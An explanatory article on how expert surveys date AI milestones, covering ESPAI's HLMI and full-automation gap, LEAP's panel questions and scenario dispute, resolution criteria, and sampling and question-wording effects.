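# Expert survey dates for AI milestones: how they are made and how to read them

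## What a survey date is and who has collected them

An expert survey date for AI is the year by which a group of specialists, taken together, gives AI a 50% chance of reaching a milestone. A milestone is any achievement for which researchers ask the specialists to give a date or a probability, from writing a bestselling novel to doing every human job. Research teams have run about a dozen such surveys since 2009. News reports and policy papers nearly always give the results as a single year.

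The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys researchers who have published at the leading AI conferences. It collected the answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio.hu, the researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave a 50% chance that every occupation will be automated by 2098.

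That is a gap of 56 years between two events that sound the same. Either 2042 or 2098 can be quoted as the survey's result correctly, but the two dates give readers very different ideas of the future. The people who ran the survey are unsure why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and question format explain part of it. Looking at what respondents fill in helps explain how one group of researchers could produce both dates.

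### From answers to a median year

Each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone, rather than a single arrival year. Some get a fixed-years question and estimate the probability that the milestone will be reached within 10 years, within 20 years, and so on. Others get a fixed-probabilities question and estimate how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

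A single forecaster's numbers show what such pairs amount to. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed meaning, as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Plot those three points with the year along the bottom and the probability up the side, draw a rising line through them, and the result is a probability curve (statisticians call it a cumulative distribution function). If $T$ is the year of arrival, the height of the curve at year $t$ is

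$$F(t) = P(T \le t).$$

The curve can only rise or stay level, since a milestone reached by 2034 has also been reached by 2035. It need not reach 100%, because the milestone may never happen. The median year is the year $m$ at which $F(m) = 0.5$, which is 2034 for Alexander.

Alexander thinks AGI is as likely to arrive after 2034 as by the end of that year. Reporting this as "Alexander expects AGI in 2034" would be wrong. His curve rises 25 percentage points between 2027 and 2034 and another 25 over the following eleven years, so his chance for 2034 itself is about 3%.

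His median date of 2034 differs from his expected date in the statistical sense, which is the average of all possible dates weighted by their probability. That average depends on how the quarter of his probability that lies beyond 2045 is distributed, which he doesn't specify. If those late dates average 2100, his mean date is about 2049. If they average 2200, it is about 2074. The median stays at 2034 in both cases, which is a good reason to prefer medians for a quantity with such a long tail, and also a reason not to use the word "expect" for them.

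The same caution applies to a group's forecast. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, the combined forecast for machines doing every task reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Anyone who planned to be ready by 2047 was overlooking a one-in-ten chance of arrival within about four years of the survey. For occupations, the corresponding dates were 2037 and 2116. The two forecasts were therefore 69 years apart at the 50% mark but only ten years apart at the 10% mark, which a comparison of medians alone would not show.

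A group's median year is also a poor guide to how far its members agree. It comes from a curve that analysts build from many individual curves, and it is generally not the year the middle respondent named. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reworked the 2023 data and shaded the range covered by the middle half of the individual curves, because earlier plots had shown only a random handful of them. He also marked the 20% and 80% points beside the 50% point.

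Finally, ESPAI tells respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption, so their forecasts exclude the possibility of a war or a worldwide halt to AI research. In the 2024 result, which headlines shorten, the researchers who answered gave, as a group, a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, if science continues undisturbed.

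### The two milestones, word for word

The milestone with the early date is high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. According to AI Impacts, respondents read that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also read instructions to ignore "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

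The milestone with the late date is full automation of labor, or FAOL. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which covers both milestones, counts an occupation as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". It includes the same exception for jury-like roles and the same reminder about feasibility. FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that, whatever the job, it would be possible to build machines that do it better than people and at lower cost.

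If the definitions are read literally, FAOL cannot come much later than HLMI, if it comes later at all. An occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one large task, so once machines beat people at every task, there is no occupation left in which people beat machines. FAOL even looks like the easier of the two, because it requires only that the machines could be built and excludes tasks that nobody does for a living. Even if nursing is more than the sum of the items on a nurse's worksheet, HLMI still covers it, because HLMI includes every task, and looking after a ward for a year is a task.

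The reminder about feasibility rules out the most obvious reason for a late answer, which is delayed adoption. Laws, trade unions, habits and slow purchasing departments can all keep people in work long after a machine could replace them, but respondents were meant to ignore this. Alexander forecasts the delay separately, giving even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of knowledge work. Even if many respondents included adoption in their FAOL answers despite the reminder, a lag of that size would account for only a small part of the 56 years.

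### Who has asked, and whom

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel conducted the first of these surveys in 2009. They questioned only 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose attendees presumably already took the idea seriously.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a larger poll from 2012 and 2013. They approached participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited AI authors, and received 170 answers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom defined this as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. ESPAI uses the same term for a much more demanding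 milestone, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the closeness of its 2042 date to Müller and Bostrom's 2040s doesn't show that the two surveys agree.

Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a survey in late 2019 among authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which appears to draw on the same fieldwork, reports 524 respondents. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Zhang's team also reworded many of the 2016 questions, including the definition of HLMI. Their date therefore does not belong in the same series as those from the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI rounds.

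ESPAI's main questions have stayed nearly identical from round to round, which makes it the only long series whose dates can be compared across rounds. The 2016 and 2022 rounds surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors. From 2023 AI Impacts recruited from six publication venues, and the number of respondents roughly quadrupled. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the size of each round. In the latest round, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and then removed people it had invited by mistake. The rate in 2023 was 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

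| ESPAI round | Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2024 dates come from Portfolio.hu's report. The 2016 dates are the survey year plus a waiting time of 45 years for HLMI and a round 120 years for FAOL, so the final 6 in 2136 comes from the survey year and doesn't imply a forecast precise to the year.

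The table gives 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 round, but Portfolio.hu gives 2059. The 2059 figure probably comes from AI Impacts' first summary of that round, which counted 37 years forward from 2022. The 2060 figure comes from the joint analysis of the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and it fits AI Impacts' remark that the HLMI date moved by only about a year between 2016 and 2022. That makes 2060 the better figure to compare with 2047, though a one-year difference matters little given how widely the individual answers vary.

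The last two dates in each row have been at least 56 years apart in every round since 2016, even though both moved earlier after 2022. Yet most readers have probably seen only the HLMI date. Adamczewski found that the HLMI results have received far more coverage than the FAOL results, and he argued that publishing two separate answers without a combined one left room for selective reading. He therefore merged the two questions into a single estimate. This gives people one number to quote, but it averages over a disagreement that nobody has fully explained.

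The newest of the large projects is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. It surveys the same panel every month, whereas ESPAI draws a new sample for each round. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as tracking what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public believe about AI, and why. The panel began with roughly 340 experts and 60 superforecasters, people selected for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Many of its questions ask for a quantity in a given year. The median expert, for example, forecast that generative AI will assist 18% of American working hours in 2030. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave, from April and May 2026. LEAP's answers are therefore much more recent than ESPAI's, the latest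 of which were collected before 2025.

### Two reasons for a late date

Two researchers might both put the median year for FAOL at 2098, and the data file would hold the same number for both, however much thought each had given it. One works on robot hands. She has thought about plumbers and nurses, knows how slowly dexterity has improved, and can name the problems she believes will take decades to solve. The other works on image compression and has never considered the question before. Automating "all occupations" sounds extremely hard to him, so he enters a year that feels far enough away.

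Alexander separates specific obstacles from general doubt in his own forecast, which few survey respondents have the space to do. For dates somewhat later than his median, he lists specific obstacles: a shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow progress more than he expects, AI could fail to learn continuously on the job, or progress could get harder near the top of the human range, where there is less training data. For dates past 2045, he mainly cites a residual uncertainty that he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

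The difference affects how a reader can use the date. The roboticist based her 2098 on claims that others can check. If a robot rewired an old house next year, she would have to bring her date forward, and if dexterity stalled for a decade, she could push it back. The other researcher had no such basis for his 2098. He could as easily have written 2070 or 2200, and a new result in robotics gives him no particular reason to change his answer. His ignorance is not evidence for a late date either, since someone who has no idea when something will happen can't rule out 2030. A minister who postpones a decision because "experts say 2098" is relying on answers like the roboticist's, but she can't tell from the published year how many respondents gave one.

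## Stating the milestone so that a date for it can be checked

The roboticist who answered 2098 had decided what "all occupations" means. Another respondent might leave out surgeons, because patients will want a human, and the two would then be giving dates for different events under the same name. Survey designers can reduce this problem by writing resolution criteria, which HLMI and FAOL lack. These are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether and when AI reached the milestone. Complete criteria specify what evidence counts, who judges it, which date is recorded, and what happens if the evidence never appears.

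### From a named test to a bare word

The easiest milestones to check are tasks that come with a test. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. LEAP asked its panel what score AI would reach on it by 2030, and the median expert answered 75%. In 2031 anyone will be able to compare that forecast with the best score. The survey designers still had to make some choices, such as which of the benchmark's difficulty tiers to include (they took the first three), but those choices left little room for dispute about the result.

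A milestone that names a theorem is easy to check, because a proof either holds or doesn't, unless the wording adds something vaguer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI will solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. If a mathematician has the strategy and an AI system proves one awkward lemma, experts could disagree about whether that help is substantial. A quarter of them put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%, and some of that gap may reflect how much help each of them had in mind. The milestone should also specify whether its date is that of the proof or the prize, because the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize.

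HLMI has a definition but no test. The definition leaves out adoption and the jury-like roles, but nobody has a list of "every task" or the job of checking each one. The milestone stays unmet as long as people still do even one task better, so a determined sceptic could hold out for decades, while an enthusiast citing the same definition might be satisfied after a hundred impressive demonstrations.

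Reports about a survey can also misstate its definitions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the ESPAI wording that respondents saw excludes that requirement. Language models drafted most of the review and its human authors checked it, but people make this mistake too, because "full automation of labor" sounds like something that has to happen in workplaces.

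Some predictions name a milestone without defining it. In October 2026 Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital published that year's *State of AI Report*, which ends with nine predictions for the following twelve months. The last is "AGI 2027", with no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade it. The report grades its own past predictions, and of the previous year's ten it counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. It judges a prediction with several conditions by all of them rather than by the easiest. That is a good rule, but it cannot be applied to a prediction with no conditions.

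Lee compares the 2027 prediction with two others. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines an "automated coder" as AI that can do an AI laboratory's coding in place of its staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, expects this in 2028. LEAP's AGI question has a median year of 2050. A newspaper could print 2027, 2028 and 2050 as three opinions about how fast AI is moving, but the 2028 date refers to coding, the 2050 date refers to nearly all office work, and it is unclear what the 2027 date refers to.

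Experts can still disagree about whether a milestone has been reached when a survey gives a one-sentence definition of it. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Given this definition, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The remaining 30% thought it was more than five years away or gave no date.

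Of the 103 respondents, 23 said that the AI described in the survey already existed, while most of the others said it was still to come. Such disagreement about the present suggests that they understood the description differently. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* interprets the "already exists" answers as a sign of continuing disagreement over the definition and over how mature the technology is. The survey's wording allows different readings, because "a wide range" could mean fifty kinds of task or all of them, and a "well-trained person" could be a good graduate or a leading specialist. The sample is small, and Cybernews did not claim that it represented the whole field, but a better sample would not have made the wording more precise.

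### Conditions, benchmarks and panels

Forecasters have tried several ways of giving a vague milestone a test. The forecasting site Metaculus replaced "AGI" with a list of conditions. Its best-known question on the subject, which opened in 2020, asks when developers will announce a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who are trying to catch it out exchange text, images and audio with it and with humans
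- assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt

Each condition is specific enough that people who disagree about AI can agree on whether a system has met it. The date to forecast is the year in which a single system first meets all four, even if systems meet three of them much earlier. A forecaster who thinks that machines will soon reason better than people but stay clumsy is therefore in effect forecasting when a system will meet the model car condition. She also has to guess whether anyone will organise the Turing test.

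Lists of conditions also hold up poorly over time. People who later checked MMLU found mistakes in its answer key, with virology among the worst subjects, so requiring 75% in every subject partly measures agreement with those mistakes. A companion Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI relied on the standard of the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test competition last held in 2019. A system could also meet all the conditions and still be unable to do most jobs. The question would then resolve, but many readers would say, with some justification, that AGI had not arrived.

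A benchmark threshold is simpler. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives them software tasks and measures how long human experts need for the same tasks. From the pattern of successes and failures, it estimates the length of task a system completes half the time, or 80% of the time. LEAP asked its panel when a system would reach 80% success on tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. An outside body publishes the number regularly, in a unit that is easy to understand. The number also rises gradually, so a forecaster can see early whether she is wrong.

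The question has to state the success rate, because it changes the estimate a great deal. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR estimate of nearly five hours at 50% success for one model in December 2025, whereas the baseline LEAP gave its panel the following April was an hour and a half at 80% success. The tasks are all software tasks, and a system that can program for a day may still be unable to run a small office for a morning. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks also often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and test questions leak into training data. When METR runs short of tasks long enough to challenge the best systems, its estimate will depend on the few that remain. If METR stops publishing estimates, any question that relies on them will have no answer.

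LEAP's AGI question avoids dependence on a single test by letting people judge. The Forecasting Research Institute asked each panelist for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this will happen if it does. The definition has a performance condition and a cost condition, and a commercially available system must meet both:

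- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, and in all sectors, the system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, going by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition is far more exact than "human level". It fixes the human standard in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better with AI's help. Two careful definitions can still have little in common. A system that beats nearly every accountant and lawyer at four times their cost would count as AGI for LEAP but not as HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper than people and includes physical work. In a footnote to the same post, the institute gives a second version that sets a different milestone. It requires "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical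 work tasks and doesn't mention cost.

Nobody will test a system on 90% of the tasks in every office occupation, so the panel's vote is used to answer the question instead. The recorded year is the one in which most of the panel agrees that the milestone has been reached. That may be well after the system goes on sale, and the Cybernews answers suggest that agreement could take a while. The median expert's date for such a vote is 2050, but the institute has planned LEAP's surveys only through 2028, so there may be no panel to ask then, or for most of the period up to 2100.

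LEAP's question at least specifies whose agreement counts and how much of it is enough. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center used a looser version that works less well, asking experts whether there will be "scientific consensus" by 2040 that AGI has been achieved. The Center's *Thoughts on Artificial General Intelligence* reports that 49% called this very or somewhat unlikely, 45% very or somewhat likely, and 6% didn't know. Someone who expects superhuman machines in 2032 could honestly answer "very unlikely" because she also expects scientists to keep disagreeing about what "AGI" means.

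### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

The institute had already had trouble with a vote of this kind. LEAP's first survey described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that seldom finds new solutions to hard problems. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. A moderate scenario lies between them. When the institute released its report on 10 November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

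Panelists had not given those probabilities. LEAP had asked them what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mismatch, and the pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out why it matters. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should give different answers to three questions that look alike:

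| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 37% |

She gets 36% by assuming that the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and with 20% probability if it isn't, which gives $0.23 \times 0.90 + 0.77 \times 0.20 = 0.36$. She gets 37% by imagining a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 will choose it otherwise. The average, weighted by her probabilities, is about 21 people. (The post gives 35%, which would fit 11 people rather than 13.) The average is her best answer because LEAP's scoring penalises the squared error. If it penalised the absolute error, her best answer would be 13 people, the number she expects if progress isn't rapid, which she thinks is more likely. Few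 panelists can have worked this out in the middle of a long survey.

Turning the calculation round shows how little the published figure reveals. Let $p$ be a panelist's probability of rapid progress, $a$ the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if it happens, and $b$ the share she expects to choose it if it doesn't. Her forecast of the share is

$$s = pa + (1-p)b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{s-b}{a-b}.$$

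With $s$ at 23%, a panelist who trusts the panel completely ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) has a $p$ of 23%. One who expects $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$ has a $p$ of about 4%. One who expects 70% to recognise rapid progress when it happens and nobody to see it when it doesn't ($a = 0.7$, $b = 0$) has a $p$ of 33%. LEAP did not ask for $a$ and $b$, so nobody can recover $p$ from the answers.

It is also unclear which question people thought they were answering. The scenario descriptions take up three and a half pages and don't repeat the question at the end, and at least one panelist, the superforecaster David Mathers, said afterwards that he had misread it. The report describes the result one way in the main text and another way in a footnote. titotal seems right to conclude that the results of this question will always need a caveat.

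The institute corrected the wording in its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question because people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. A plain probability of "rapid progress" could then never be scored, but a forecast of the panel's vote could be, by counting the votes. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, gave the example of a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob can still usefully predict his colleagues' answers, and researchers can reward him for accuracy. Karger also thought the critics were making too much of one question, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings.

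titotal accepts that last point and does not dispute the rest of the report. The trouble with Bob is that a single number can't separate his view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid" may think that rapid progress is an even bet and that the panel will recognise it, or may think that the panel will answer at random. titotal would have asked for the plain probability first, and then for the panel's most likely choice, or for the share of the panel that will agree if progress is in fact rapid. This costs the respondent a few more minutes and gives the institute both a belief it can report and a forecast it can score.

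The correction doesn't address Bouchard's other complaint. The slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, yet forecasters on Metaculus put a reliable general household robot in mid-2032. Panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no lower option to choose, and the label "slow" may have made substantial progress look like the minimum. The institute answered that "best match" covers slower worlds too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Such wide disagreement over a page of detailed description suggests that a longer definition can do only so much to make readers agree on whether a milestone has been reached.

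### How much of the spread comes from the definition

When respondents read a milestone in different ways, their dates spread out for two reasons: each of them is unsure when the event will happen, and they have different events in mind. Statisticians can separate the two. Let $T$ be the arrival year and $D$ the definition that a respondent has in mind, and measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Then

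$$\operatorname{Var}(T) = E[\operatorname{Var}(T \mid D)] + \operatorname{Var}(E[T \mid D]).$$

The first term on the right is the average spread within each definition, and the second is the spread between the definitions' mean years.

In a hypothetical survey about "human-level AI", half the respondents think of a system that can do most office work competently, and their dates have a mean of 2032 and a standard deviation of 4 years. The other half think of machines that can do everything, including nursing and plumbing, and their dates have a mean of 2060 and a standard deviation of 10 years. The average variance within the groups is $(4^2 + 10^2)/2 = 58$. Each group's mean is 14 years from the overall mean of 2046, so the variance between the groups is $14^2 = 196$. The total variance is 254, a standard deviation of about 16 years, and 77% of the variance comes from the difference in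 definitions.

The median year is no better than the mean as a summary here. If both groups' dates follow bell curves, the combined curve reaches 50% in 2040. By then, the office-work milestone has a 98% chance of having arrived and the everything milestone has a 2% chance. Hardly anyone in the survey would think 2040 a likely year for the event they had in mind, yet the headline would be "experts say 2040".

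More knowledge about AI would do little to narrow this spread. If every respondent became twice as certain, halving both standard deviations, the overall one would fall only from 15.9 years to 14.5. Settling the definition would reduce it to 4 or 10 years, depending on which reading was chosen. The definition matters even if few respondents hold the second reading. When the share who hold it is $w$, the variance between the readings is $w(1-w) \times 28^2$. If only one respondent in ten were thinking of nurses and plumbers, the definition would still account for 74% of the total variance.

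The formula requires a mean year, so it applies only to the part of each forecast in which the milestone arrives, and a few respondents who answer with the year 3000 can outweigh all the others. The analyst also has to know which reading each respondent had in mind, and few surveys include a question about this.

A good definition does not make experts agree, either. The LEAP report splits the variation in forecasts in a similar way, but by forecaster instead of by definition, across all the questions that let panelists express their uncertainty. Panelists' own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variation and disagreement between panelists for the other 51%, although many of those questions concern well-defined quantities such as electricity use. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that definitions explain some of the disagreement over AGI dates, but that much of it remains when people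 share a definition and look at the same data. Fixing the definition still helps because the remaining disagreement is then about AI rather than about what the milestone means.

### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose a survey is to include the question "When will AI be as good as a human accountant?" Some respondents will picture bookkeeping software and others a trusted adviser who has known the firm for twenty years. A checkable version might run as follows:

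> In what year will an AI system on public sale first pass this test? Before the survey opens, the organisers collect 200 jobs that accountants completed for small businesses in 2025 and keep them sealed. Each job took 2 to 40 hours. The system receives the files the accountant had and works without human help. Three qualified accountants compare its work with the original, without knowing which is which. The system passes if at least two of the three rate its work at least as good as the original on at least 160 jobs, and running it costs no more than the accountants charged. The organisers test the leading systems every December until 2045 and record the year of the first pass. If no system has passed by then, they record "after 2045". If they stop testing early, the question is void.

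Two people with opposite views of AI could read this statement and agree, in any given December, on whether the milestone had been reached, because it specifies the judges, the evidence, the date and what to do if the evidence never appears. The cost condition excludes systems that succeed only by spending a fortune on computing power.

The test leaves out much of accountancy, though. The accountant's files contain only what the client sent, so the test can't show whether a system would notice that an invoice was missing and ask for it. It also leaves out jobs that last for months, as well as signing the accounts and taking responsibility for them. The figure of 160 is arbitrary, and at 190 the date might be years later. By 2040, work from 2025 may be poor evidence of what accountants do. A company seeking publicity could train a system specifically on small-business accounts and pass early,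 without the system gaining much ability at other work. Respondents also have to read a long paragraph instead of one line, and some will read it badly, as LEAP found.

Someone planning training for accountants cares about the vague question, which the date for the test only partly answers. Researchers can ask both questions, as titotal proposed for LEAP, using the vague one to learn what respondents believe and the detailed one to find out later how well they forecast. They can then ask each respondent how many years she expects between AI passing the test and AI matching a human accountant, as she understands that phrase. Someone who answers "none" has a different job in mind from someone who answers "thirty", and the analyst can see this before averaging their dates.

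## Choosing respondents and wording the question

After choosing a milestone, a survey designer has to decide whom to ask and how to word the question. In ESPAI's 2023 round, the wording made the larger difference. Respondents with a first degree from Asia predicted HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Two versions of the same question, assigned at random, gave dates 17 years apart, and asking about all occupations instead of every task moved the date by 69 years.

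### How ESPAI finds its respondents

ESPAI invites researchers who have recently published papers, rather than people chosen for their perceived expertise. For the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published the previous year at five conferences and in one journal. They found e-mail addresses for 92% of them, though some 1,600 messages bounced. They received 2,778 replies from the 18,459 working addresses. Anyone can check a selection rule like this, and it leaves the organisers little room to favour people who agree with them, but it gives a doctoral student with one co-authored paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory.

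The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that strong views about AI risk would have less influence on who took part. But it linked to earlier rounds, which recipients could look up. To test whether payment would increase responses, the team offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered it to everyone. Half the respondents took 16 minutes or less.

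The response rate was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. That sounds poor, but AI Impacts cites a 2003 analysis in which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%, and a similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. The rate alone says little about how wrong the result is. If $r$ is the response rate, $\bar{y}_R$ the average answer of those who replied and $\bar{y}_N$ the average that the others would have given, the error in the survey's average is

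$$(1-r)\,(\bar{y}_R - \bar{y}_N).$$

If the people who didn't reply would have named dates ten years later than those who did, the survey's average is 8.5 years too early at a response rate of 15% and 9 years too early at 10%. If they would have given the same answers, even a 10% response rate doesn't bias the average. The fall from 15% to 10% therefore matters much less than how much the two groups differ.

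Grace and colleagues looked for such differences in 2023 by comparing public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the overall rate, and people from Asia at 84%. Most of these characteristics had no statistically significant link with the date given for HLMI, but region did.

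About 39% of the respondents whose region is known had studied in Asia. If people who had studied there replied at 84% of the overall rate, they made up about 46% of those invited. Their dates are 11 years earlier, so correcting the regional shortfall of 7 percentage points would make the average date less than a year earlier.

Comparing public records can't identify people who declined because of their opinions. Katja Grace knows of a few, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up something like 10% of those who didn't reply. AI safety researchers, on the other hand, probably reply more often than most. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts can't have dominated the sample, but few of the people who supplied the dates had studied the question closely.

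In 2023, 95% of people who answered any question reached the end of the survey, compared with 73% the year before. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Another 492 people opened the survey but left without answering anything, after seeing at most three pages.

According to Portfolio.hu, the organisers think that the 2024 ESPAI sample underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues from which the invitation list is drawn. Payments and reminders can't recruit people who weren't invited, and comparing respondents with non-respondents won't reveal the gap, since both groups come from the list. The omission probably makes ESPAI's dates later, because these researchers work with models that the public hasn't seen, and the heads of their companies expect much faster progress than LEAP's median expert does.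 But company heads also have products to sell, and nobody knows how closely their staff agree with them.

### How much the choice of group matters

LEAP gives the cleanest comparison between kinds of respondent because they all answer the same question at the same time. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked in spring 2026 when AI would reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

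The same three groups hardly disagreed about the near future. Their median forecasts for the longest task AI would be able to do at that success rate by the end of 2026 were 3.5, 3.4 and 3 hours. In effect, the experts thought getting from about three hours to eight would take about three years, and the public thought it would take ten. On AGI, the superforecasters and experts were again close, with medians of 2047 and 2050 for the year of the panel's vote. Choosing between these two groups would have changed the date by only two or three years.

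In each of the first three ESPAI rounds, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Raising the share of respondents from Asia from 40% to 60% would move a survey's average date about two years earlier, even if nobody changed their mind. Citation counts and years in the field showed no significant effect, but each group compared had only 36 to 65 people, so these comparisons could easily have missed a difference of several years.

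In a February 2026 poll before a summit on existential risk, 59 leaders in AI safety gave much earlier dates. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the latest answer was 2045. The poll defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, which is an easier milestone than HLMI, and they answered more than a year after ESPAI's latest respondents. They had also chosen their careers partly because they think powerful AI may come soon. People who expect it in 2090 have less reason to work on its dangers, so they are less likely to be invited.

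Half of the safety leaders' answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Among the 2023 ESPAI respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 2030 to 2073. People who join a field for similar reasons tend to agree whether or not those reasons are good, so the safety leaders' narrower range isn't necessarily a sign of better knowledge. Sarma and colleagues raise a milder version of this worry about surveys of AI researchers in general, who may be more optimistic than other people about what their field can achieve.

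### Naming a year and judging a year

ESPAI randomly assigns each respondent to fixed-years or fixed-probabilities questions and uses the same type throughout to avoid confusion. In the 2023 survey, 837 people estimated the probability of HLMI by given years, and 875 estimated the years in which HLMI would reach given probabilities. The first group's combined curve reached 50% in 2057 (after 34 years) and the second group's in 2040 (after 17 years). Because the assignment was random, a difference this large must come from the form of the question.

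The raw answers, which Tom Adamczewski tabulated for AI Impacts, show the contradiction without any curve fitting. These are the median answers for HLMI:

| Chance of HLMI | Years ahead, when respondents named the year | Years ahead, when respondents judged the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 |
| 30% | not asked | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 90% | 50 | not asked |

The median answer was 20 years when respondents were asked how many years until HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, but 30% when they were asked how likely it was within 20 years. At both probability levels where the columns can be compared, respondents placed HLMI exactly twice as far away when they estimated the chance instead of the number of years.

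The same thing happens with more ordinary milestones. In the fixed-years form, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could fully do the job of a retail salesperson by 2043. Among respondents who were asked to name the year when that chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

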